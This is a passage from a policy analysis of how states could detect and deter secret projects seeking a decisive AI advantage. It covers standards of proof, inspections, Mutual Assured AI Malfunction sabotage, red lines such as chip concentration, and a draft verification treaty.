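| C equals B, odds double monthly, advantage in 6 months | 84% | 2.4 | 67% |
| C is ten times B | 98% | 5.7 | 39% |
| B is ten times C | 34%, already exceeded | 0 | 100% |
| Odds rise by a quarter each month | 70% | 3.8 | 53% |
| Odds quadruple each month | 90% | 1.6 | 76% |
| Advantage in 2 years | 95% | 4.1 | 84% |

A punisher with better evidence can demand more certainty and still act sooner. If the evidence improves slowly, the punisher should settle for less certainty, even though reaching it will probably take longer.

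Carrying out the penalty takes time too. If sanctions need three months to take effect, there is a 39% chance that the advantage arrives in the meantime, so B is worth 61% of its full value. The basic threshold then rises from 50% to 62%, because the delay doesn't reduce the harm to an innocent party. Slow penalties therefore require more certainty and leave less time to gather evidence.

*Grab It Before It's Gone* (Campbell, Gaitsgori and colleagues, 2025) analyses a more general version of the problem. Someone watches noisy evidence about whether a reward is good or bad, and can claim it only until an unpredictable deadline. An example is an employer interviewing a candidate who may accept another job. The certainty worth waiting for never falls below the equivalent of C / (C + B), and in all the paper's examples it approaches that level as the last possible deadline gets closer.

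In their examples, a larger gain does not always justify acting on less evidence, because in this model it also makes the evidence clearer, which makes waiting more useful. Something similar may be true of secret AI projects, since a bigger project is more important to stop but also leaves more traces.

The required certainty should also fall over time if the danger is growing. Frazier and Yu, in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, prove this for a decision-maker whose risk of running out of time increases over time. The risk does increase for a project with several steps, although the examples above treat it as constant. When C equals B and the odds double monthly, the formula gives a required certainty of 95% if the advantage is arriving at a rate of once every two years, 84% at once every six months, and 63% at once a month. The punisher would have to guess which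 stage the project had reached.

### How better evidence can weaken deterrence

Seeking too much certainty can weaken deterrence even if evidence takes no time to collect. In Baliga and colleagues' model, at most one potential attacker gets a chance to attack and decides whether to take it. The defender then sees noisy evidence and decides whom to punish.

Punishing a guilty party raises the defender's payoff by y, a number between 0 and 1, and punishing an innocent one lowers it by 1 − y. The defender therefore punishes a suspect if the probability of guilt is above 1 − y. This is the same threshold as before, with B = y and C = 1 − y. As in the earlier example of states A and B, the probability of guilt also depends on how often the defender expects each party to attack.

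In one example, the only potential attacker is North Korea, and punishment would hurt it three times as much as an attack would benefit it. The United States punishes only if it is at least 50% sure that North Korea attacked. Suspicious evidence appears after three-quarters of attacks, but also a quarter of the time when there is no attack. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour, North Korea attacks a quarter of the time, and the United States punishes it in two-thirds of the cases where suspicious evidence appears.

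The United States then learns to recognise a snippet of code that only North Korea uses. It finds the snippet in a quarter of North Korea's attacks and always punishes those. But suspicious evidence without the snippet is now less convincing. If North Korea still attacked a quarter of the time, such evidence would imply only a 40% chance of guilt, and the United States would no longer act on it. It would then punish only a quarter of North Korea's attacks, which is too few to outweigh a gain worth a third of the penalty. North Korea therefore attacks more often, until evidence without the snippet is again worth acting on. In the new equilibrium, it attacks a third of the time.

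Better evidence doesn't always have this effect. In the model, reducing false alarms never weakens deterrence, and neither does detecting more attacks if the defender can tell who carried them out. But detecting more attacks without being able to identify the attacker can weaken it. In another example, Iran gets better at noticing Israeli attacks but mistakes many of them for Saudi ones. It can no longer trust its evidence against either country enough to retaliate, so both attack whenever they can. A search that found more secret data centres without revealing their owners might cause the same problem.

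The defender does better if it can commit to a policy in advance. It then punishes more often after at least some kinds of evidence, usually the clearest, and each potential attacker attacks less often, or at least no more often, than before. The defender may punish less after ambiguous evidence, because a larger share of alarms are false when there are fewer attacks. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019), in *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, recommend a similar mixture for US policy, with aggressive retaliation when the origin of an attack is clear and restraint when it isn't.

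The 2020 model doesn't include the passage of time, so the defender has no option to wait for more evidence and an attacker can't escape punishment by winning first. The deadline is therefore a separate reason not to insist on proof, and it applies even when better evidence would strengthen deterrence. It also makes waiting more dangerous, because a government that holds back after an ambiguous cyberattack can respond to the next one, but it may not get another chance after a successful bid for decisive advantage.

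### When several governments have to agree

A group of governments also sets a standard of proof through its voting rule. Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, models a coalition of four members that vote on whether to retaliate. In one of the settings, each member votes to retaliate with a probability of 75% after a real attack and 10% after a false alarm. By Aambø's formulas, the results are:

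| Votes required | Chance of retaliating after a real attack | Chance of retaliating after a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 34% |
| 2 | 95% | 5% |
| 3 | 74% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 32% | 0.01% |

Requiring unanimity almost eliminates mistaken retaliation, but a violator would escape about two times in three. Across 13 hypothetical settings, a rule requiring two votes led on average to retaliation after 92% of real attacks and 12% of false alarms. These figures assume the members judge independently. Allies usually share intelligence, so one wrong report could mislead all four. Requiring several votes would then protect an innocent party less than the table shows.

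### Reversible steps during an inquiry

The parties can take milder steps while they investigate, such as demanding an inspection or suspending chip deliveries. They can act on weaker evidence because an innocent suspect loses much less. Suppose C equals B for full sanctions, and a two-month suspension does an innocent suspect a twentieth as much harm as the sanctions would but brings a quarter of the benefit if the suspect is guilty. The threshold for the suspension is then 17%, so the parties could impose it on all five suspects while each was still 20% likely to be guilty.

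An interim measure is most useful if it slows the project. In the basic example, halving the rate at which the advantage arrives would raise the certainty worth waiting for from 84% to 90%, and the chance that punishment is still possible when that certainty is reached from 67% to 76%. But suspending chip deliveries would hardly slow the secret training project, which already has its chips.

A demand for inspection could do more, because the suspect's response is evidence. Suppose 80% of guilty parties would refuse, and 10% of innocent ones would too because they have secrets to protect. A refusal would multiply the odds of guilt by eight, as much as three months of investigation in the example, and raise the probability of guilt from 50% to 89%. Agreement would lower it from 50% to 18%, even before the inspection began.

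However, a punisher with a mild option may use it in place of a severe penalty. Baliga and colleagues find that giving the defender an additional, less destructive weapon can weaken deterrence for this reason. In the example above, a punisher that had to choose between the two measures would prefer the suspension whenever its certainty was between 17% and 56%. Below 50%, this strengthens deterrence because the violator would otherwise face no penalty. Between 50% and 56%, the violator gets a suspension instead of full sanctions. The parties could avoid this substitution by agreeing beforehand that a suspension never replaces the final penalty.

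### How a violator can exploit an inquiry

Demanding an inspection warns the violator, which can copy its model elsewhere, delete the records and move some of the chips before the inspectors arrive. The parties might therefore keep their suspicions secret until they are ready to inspect, although this would delay any interim measures.

A violator that knows how bad a refusal looks can also agree to the inspection and then stall. It might spend a month negotiating which rooms the inspectors can enter and another negotiating what equipment they can bring. If the advantage arrives after six months on average, each month of delay gives the violator a 15% chance of winning, and three months give it 39%. It might also open one harmless building and ask for chip deliveries to resume in return.

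The parties can discourage stalling by setting a date after which they treat delay as refusal. They can also keep the suspension in place until the inspection is complete, so that a suspect who wants chips has a reason to hurry. A better first demand might be that the suspect switch off its chips and let inspectors seal the building, because the project could not progress there while the two sides argued about access.

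These rules make false accusations more tempting. A government could accuse a foreign competitor just to interrupt its supply of chips, and the competitor would have to open its data centre to end the suspension. If suspensions expired after a month unless the accuser produced new evidence, innocent parties would be safer, but a guilty one would only have to stall for a month. The parties could keep the stricter rule and require the accuser to pay compensation if the inspection found nothing, though a government might still make the accusation if it expected to gain more from the interruption than it would have to pay.

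## Setting the trigger for action earlier

A punisher that would otherwise act too late can respond when someone gathers the necessary chips, starts a large training run or hands AI research over to AI systems, rather than wait for a finished project and a proven culprit. This gains time, and some of these acts are easier to observe than their results. But an earlier act is also more likely to be innocent, and a severe response to it is harder to justify.

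### Sabotage instead of punishment

The best-known proposal for acting early is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks and colleagues published in March 2025 with the United States and China mainly in mind. Under MAIM, each country spies on the other's AI projects and announces which ones it would treat as a bid for dominance. The main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. If a rival seems to be starting one, the other country interferes. It might first covertly degrade a training run, then escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. A government that expects this has less reason to start such a project, and may prefer to negotiate limits and accept inspections.

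This works only if the projects stay vulnerable, so Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people.

MAIM is mostly deterrence by denial, so the saboteur doesn't have to name a culprit, and the response time doesn't include attribution. In the middle estimates for the secret training project, sabotage would therefore come after nine months instead of 15.

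But the deadline may come sooner. In the middle case for the violator, the project has a capable system after six months and can copy it within hours. Saboteurs who arrive in month nine can no longer destroy the model, but they can still destroy the chips, which the project needs for its research until about month 15. In the short case, the violator has won after six months. MAIM still depends on timely detection, because even a government that skips attribution has to find the project's site before it can sabotage it.

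### How often sabotage has to succeed

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a commentary for the research organisation RAND, objects that a government whose project is wrecked by saboteurs loses about as much as it would by giving the project up in advance. So it might as well attempt the project.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let V be the value of a decisive advantage, K the cost of the project and h the chance that sabotage stops it for good. If the saboteurs do nothing else, they deter the project only if

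h > 1 − K / V

If the project costs a tenth of what victory is worth, sabotage has to succeed more than 90% of the time to deter it. If the project costs a hundredth, the threshold is 99%. In the first example, a 45% chance of success would be enough if the saboteurs also did other damage equal to the value of victory whenever they stopped the project. But that damage would be punishment, with all the risks of war that denial was supposed to reduce.

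In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reaches the same conclusion and doubts that sabotage could come close to such success rates. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI developers watch their training runs closely and can go back to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis had seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both without stopping either. Abecassis admits that this is a limited sample.

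Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could sabotage hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that leading AI projects are easy to disrupt. They need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that companies can't easily move them underground. Most AI companies have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Hendrycks and Khoja also think MAIM would be useful against a government that refused to stop. The government would have to divert money from research to protection, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

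This reply is more convincing for a leading company than for a small secret project, although the secret project would be easier to destroy. Rivals know where many of the largest data centres are but might have to attack a great many. The secret project occupies a single building that nobody has found.

Sabotage can also protect the balance of power where it would not deter anyone, because it delays the leader. If a rival is six months behind and nobody yet has a decisive advantage, a six-month delay may let the rival catch up.

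A government might not dare to do this, however. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the victim can threaten the saboteur in turn. In 2018, for example, the United States declared that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change once governments understand what superintelligence could do, just as attitudes changed towards nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but a violator could win before that happens.

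### A red line at automated research

MIRI tests MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence, drawing partly on earlier work by Mazarr:

1. Nobody can commit the unwanted act without crossing the red line.
2. The deterring state can monitor the line.
3. It can explain clearly where the line is.
4. It credibly has the means to carry out its threat.
5. It credibly has the will to do so.
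6. The threatened cost is greater than the net gain from the act.
7. The other side responds to costs and benefits.

The calculation above concerns the sixth condition, and the disputes over missiles and nuclear escalation concern the fourth and fifth. But MIRI considers the first three the main weakness, because MAIM's clearest red line is fully automated AI research. Once a state has systems capable of it, very little may separate ordinary use from a decisive advantage, because a system that writes commercial software during the day could work on its own successor at night.

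A state can also approach the line in small steps, a tactic known as salami slicing. AI systems might do 60% of a company's research this spring, 70% in the autumn and 80% the following year. Each step resembles the last, so a rival that tolerated one will find it hard to justify bombing the next. A foreign intelligence service also has to judge this progress from outside. MIRI adds that even developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and that they may make it much more capable after its main training is over.

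Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months to years, which would give rivals time to act. They also argue that a red line does not have to be precise. American generals have indicated that the United States might use nuclear weapons after a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure. They have not said how destructive the attack would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Delaney gives the similar example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. No one has defined exactly when NATO would shoot one down, but Russia is still more careful than it would be if NATO never did.

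Both examples involve sudden acts. People notice a blackout on the day it happens, and a radar operator can see an aircraft cross a border. The automation of research, however, has been gradual so far, and the evidence is mixed. A government could have cited METR's findings at Anthropic to justify acting, or AI's failures at open-ended research to justify waiting.

Hendrycks and Khoja also reply that early, mild sabotage can itself show a rival which actions will provoke a response. This fits badly with their argument that sabotage can deter even if the victim can't tell who did it. If an AI company finds that a training run has failed, it may look for a bug and try again, as the Iranians blamed faulty parts for the damage Stuxnet did. To convey a warning, the saboteur has to let the victim know the failure was deliberate, and probably who caused it.

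MIRI also finds a circular argument in MAIM. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but a state needs something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to start with espionage and move on to formal verification. That could work for a red line that spies can see, such as a very large data centre. It would be much harder for automated research, which might take place inside a data centre that everyone already knows about.

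### Mistaken attacks and missed breakthroughs

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a state planning to act early would have to rely on intelligence that is often untrustworthy. Spies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms leave fewer traces. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said they were surprised by what it had achieved with limited resources. Progress may also come in bursts that end before analysts have understood them. At least a dozen American companies are developing advanced models, some at several sites, and each government has good reason to mislead the other about its progress.

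A state can therefore make two kinds of mistake. It might attack because it mistakes a Chinese chip stockpile, meant for an ordinary cloud service, for a bid for dominance. Or it might miss a real breakthrough and let a rival gain a decisive advantage. Because the second mistake seems much worse, a frightened government may attack on weak evidence. Its rival knows this and so has a reason to attack first.

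Even good analysts are likely to raise a false alarm if they watch enough projects. Suppose they watch 50 ordinary projects and, for each one, have a 2% chance per year of mistaking it for a bid for dominance. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 64%. Mazarr quotes a passage in which Rehman and his two co-authors feared that such mistakes could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

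Hendrycks and Khoja accept most of these dangers but blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that governments would spy on each other and consider attacking even without MAIM, which would at least give them agreed steps and a reason to talk. They are right that poor intelligence would be dangerous without MAIM, but a government that has promised to strike before a rival succeeds has less time to check an alarm than one that has not. The danger is smaller if the government's first response is to demand an inspection.

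Mazarr would rather have the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Mazarr thinks superintelligence will probably emerge unevenly and over many steps, so there may never be a single moment when one side could disarm the other. Mazarr recommends that governments concentrate on keeping up with their rivals and protecting their infrastructure, computer networks and ability to retaliate. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes making the AI sector more resilient.

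Resilience reduces the harm done by responding late because it lengthens the time a violator needs to gain a decisive advantage. If better-protected command systems add a year to that time, the punisher has another year to act. Resilience helps even if nobody agrees on a red line.

However, Mazarr's plan includes hiding, dispersing and hardening parts of the AI sector that must be visible and vulnerable for MAIM to work. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a rival that hardened its projects and refused to negotiate would confirm its hostile intentions. Hardening could therefore reassure the government that does it but alarm its rival. Protecting power grids and nuclear forces avoids most of this problem, because those defences don't hide AI research.

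### Delaney's estimate

Delaney breaks the case for MAIM into three claims and gives each a rough probability, assuming for simplicity that the United States leads and China is the saboteur:

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States develops superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
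| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

The product is about 25%, which Delaney describes as the chance that these dynamics slow AI development by at least six months, and possibly much longer.

By Delaney's definitions, though, the first two claims are enough for a six-month delay, and the product of their probabilities is 42%. The 25% is better understood as the chance that China causes such a delay and the United States then gives way. It also leaves out the best outcome for deterrence, in which the United States expects sabotage and never races. Delaney mentions this outcome but gives it no separate probability.

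The inputs are personal judgements. If each is ten percentage points higher, the product is 39%, and if each is ten points lower, it is 15%. Delaney's main doubts are about Chinese officials rather than technology. They might dismiss forecasts of superintelligence as science fiction, or accept them but find an attack on American data centres unthinkable. A war over Taiwan could quickly make such an attack thinkable.

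The estimate also provides little information about undiscovered projects. Delaney treats secret attempts to break out of a stable MAIM regime as a further question, which depends on how well the parties can verify compliance.

### Four possible red lines

MIRI suggests moving the red line back to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. The draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues regulates both, along with training runs and AI research. The following table compares four possible red lines and shows the months that would remain between each one and a decisive advantage in the short and middle cases described earlier.

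| Red line | Short case | Middle case | Legitimate activity affected | Ease of monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making or selling AI chips without monitoring | More than 6 months | More than 24 months | All makers and buyers of AI chips | Good for new chips, poor for chips already sold |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents at an undeclared site | 6 months | 24 months | Most owners of AI clusters | Good for very large sites, poor for small ones |
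| Training beyond the agreed limits | 2–5 months | 18–24 months | Developers of new general-purpose models | Fairly good at declared sites, poor elsewhere |
| Fully automating AI research | 5 months | About 15 months | Very little, if inspectors can tell it from ordinary use | Poor |

Moving the red line from automated research to the concentration of chips gains about nine months in the middle case but only one month in the short case. The violator in the short case steals a model that can already do nearly all the research, so it crosses the last line in the table as soon as it runs the model, possibly before it has trained anything. An earlier red line is therefore most useful against a project that is still far from its goal.

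Chip production offers the earliest warning. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. China is developing its own supply chain, but a secret one would be very hard to build. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the industry that makes them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. They rejected this option because it would also end the safe uses of AI. Their draft would instead track every new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and allow a cap on annual production so that no party can build a large stockpile.

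The draft treats sales of chips more leniently than sales of the equipment that makes them, because chips last only a few years, whereas a country could join the agreement, build factories and then leave with the ability to make chips for many years. These sales rules would not locate chips that are already missing, and the secret training project could have bought its several thousand before the agreement began.

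A limit on concentrations of chips applies to those as well. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find sites with 10,000 chips fairly easily, but think they may struggle to find sites with fewer than 100. They still set the limit at 16 because a higher one would let a violator do too much. With lower-precision arithmetic than the earlier examples assumed, 16 H100s could reach 10^24 operations in about two years. Few individuals own that many, but universities and companies often do, and they would have to declare them or move them to a monitored data centre.

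Training limits come closer to the dangerous activity, but a project could avoid a limit on new models by building on an existing one. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and anyone can download some of them. The draft therefore also bans adding more than 10^23 operations of training to an existing model. The secret project's 5,000 chips would exceed that limit in about 14 hours. But if the project only runs a stolen model without retraining it, it breaks no training limit.

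Inspectors could prevent most training at a declared data centre by connecting the chips with slow cables, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does, at least with the methods of 2025. They would find it far harder to tell what a running model was being used for. Scher and colleagues thought this acceptable in August 2025 because existing models did not obviously seem able to advance AI research very much. METR's findings at Anthropic make that assumption harder to defend. The draft warns that once AI can automate much of AI development, an agreement has to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones.

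Inspectors could also watch researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 of them, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They propose interviews and checks on where these people work. This might expose a project in its early stages, but there would be fewer people to interview once AI systems were doing the research.

Every early line affects some harmless activity. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP) objects to applying arms control's method of counting and capping weapons to a technology with as many uses as AI. Countries compete over the inputs, such as chips, factories, talent and energy, and a limit on those affects the whole economy. The objection is strongest against a ban and weaker against a duty to declare, since a hospital that registers its computing cluster loses some privacy but can keep using it. The concentration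 of chips seems the best of the four as a main red line, because it applies to both old and new chips and outsiders can at least sometimes see it. Tracking chip production would make that line easier to enforce.

### What to do when someone crosses an early line

Setting the trigger earlier can greatly reduce the penalty needed to deter. Suppose a reseller's records reveal the secret training project's chip order a month before the chips arrive, rather than someone finding the building six months after they arrive. If the later stages still take nine months, punishment comes eight months into the project instead of 15. By the earlier formula, the penalty needed falls from 0.90 to 0.40 times the prize if the advantage takes two years on average, and from 12 to about 2.9 times the prize if it takes six months.

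Few governments would impose even the smaller of those penalties over an order for chips, because the buyer might be planning to rent them to film studios. But the other parties could stop the shipment, which would delay an innocent buyer by a few weeks and might end a guilty project. Early action is most credible when weak evidence triggers only a mild response.

The draft sets short deadlines for the first steps. A party accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the agreement's governing council approves an inspection, the host country has to admit inspectors within 24 hours. In principle, they could be inside the building about a week after the first complaint. The draft also treats any unauthorised AI development beyond its training limits as an attempt to create superintelligence, so the accuser doesn't have to prove what the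 project was for.

If sanctions and similar measures fail, or in an emergency, any party may take "protective actions", from cyberattacks to military strikes on AI hardware. It must announce its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and the other parties promise not to retaliate. This resembles MAIM, but adds a published red line and a procedure to follow before anyone attacks.

The council starts with only two members, the United States and China, and it can approve an inspection only by consensus. Either country could therefore veto an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to drop the matter or act alone on the evidence it had, which is the situation the procedure is meant to prevent. The 24 hours' notice is another weakness, because officials can search people and vehicles leaving the site, but the owner can still send a copy of the model over the internet.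 The draft also normally allows no more than 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, so the parties would need good tips.

### Warning each other without setting a limit

Countries that won't accept a limit on training might still agree to warn each other. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size before it started. They could train whatever they liked, as long as they also allowed monitoring. An undeclared run above that size would be a violation even if the resulting model were harmless.

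Reciprocal warning would reduce the risk of surprise. A country that learned of a rival's large run could speed up its own work or strengthen its defences before the run finished. Daley thinks both sides might accept such a bargain if neither expected a small lead to last, and if the burden of emergency efforts to catch up would outweigh the benefits of secrecy. A country confident of winning a lasting advantage would refuse, because a warning would help its rival to stop it. So reciprocal warning is easiest to agree on when a decisive advantage seems unlikely. It might also appeal to a leader that is unsure how long it will stay ahead.

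Even a warning requires access, which reveals secrets. Daley draws on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who use this problem to explain why arms control is rare. A state has to show enough to prove that it is complying, but this may also reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a war. The problem is worst where permitted and forbidden activities share a building. A state can count a rival's missile silos by satellite without learning much else. But a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector checking which one it makes may also learn the owner's trade secrets.

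Outsiders can see a large computing cluster's power supply and cooling, but the same chips may serve customers, scientists and the military. To check the size of a training run, inspectors might ask for chip inventories, records of use and measurements of network traffic. They could also use this information to learn how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do military work.

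Hourly records would expose a forbidden run sooner than monthly ones, but they would also let a rival learn far more about how a laboratory works. Daley expects a vicious circle in which a country that fears espionage gives inspectors less data, leaving more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement then use that doubt to demand stricter inspection, which increases the fear of espionage. Better AI tools for analysing the data can detect more violations, but they can also extract more secrets from the same records.

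Negotiators of a nuclear test ban also had to decide how much doubt to accept, which measurement alone could not settle. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete ban, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

As a partial remedy, Daley proposes monitoring that separates evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected country check what the inspectors have collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that their methods would work against a hostile state. Daley wants the two countries to start testing such systems together before they negotiate. Scientists spent two decades on similar preparations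 for the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty, and AI negotiators will probably have less time.

The monitoring also has to be fast enough for the runs it covers. Daley writes that it provides "information, not a warning" if it detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model. A run of 10^24 operations takes about six days on 5,000 H100s, so a monthly report would usually arrive after it had finished. A run of 5 × 10^26 operations takes nearly five months on 100,000 H100s, so monthly reports would give a rival several chances to respond before the run ended.
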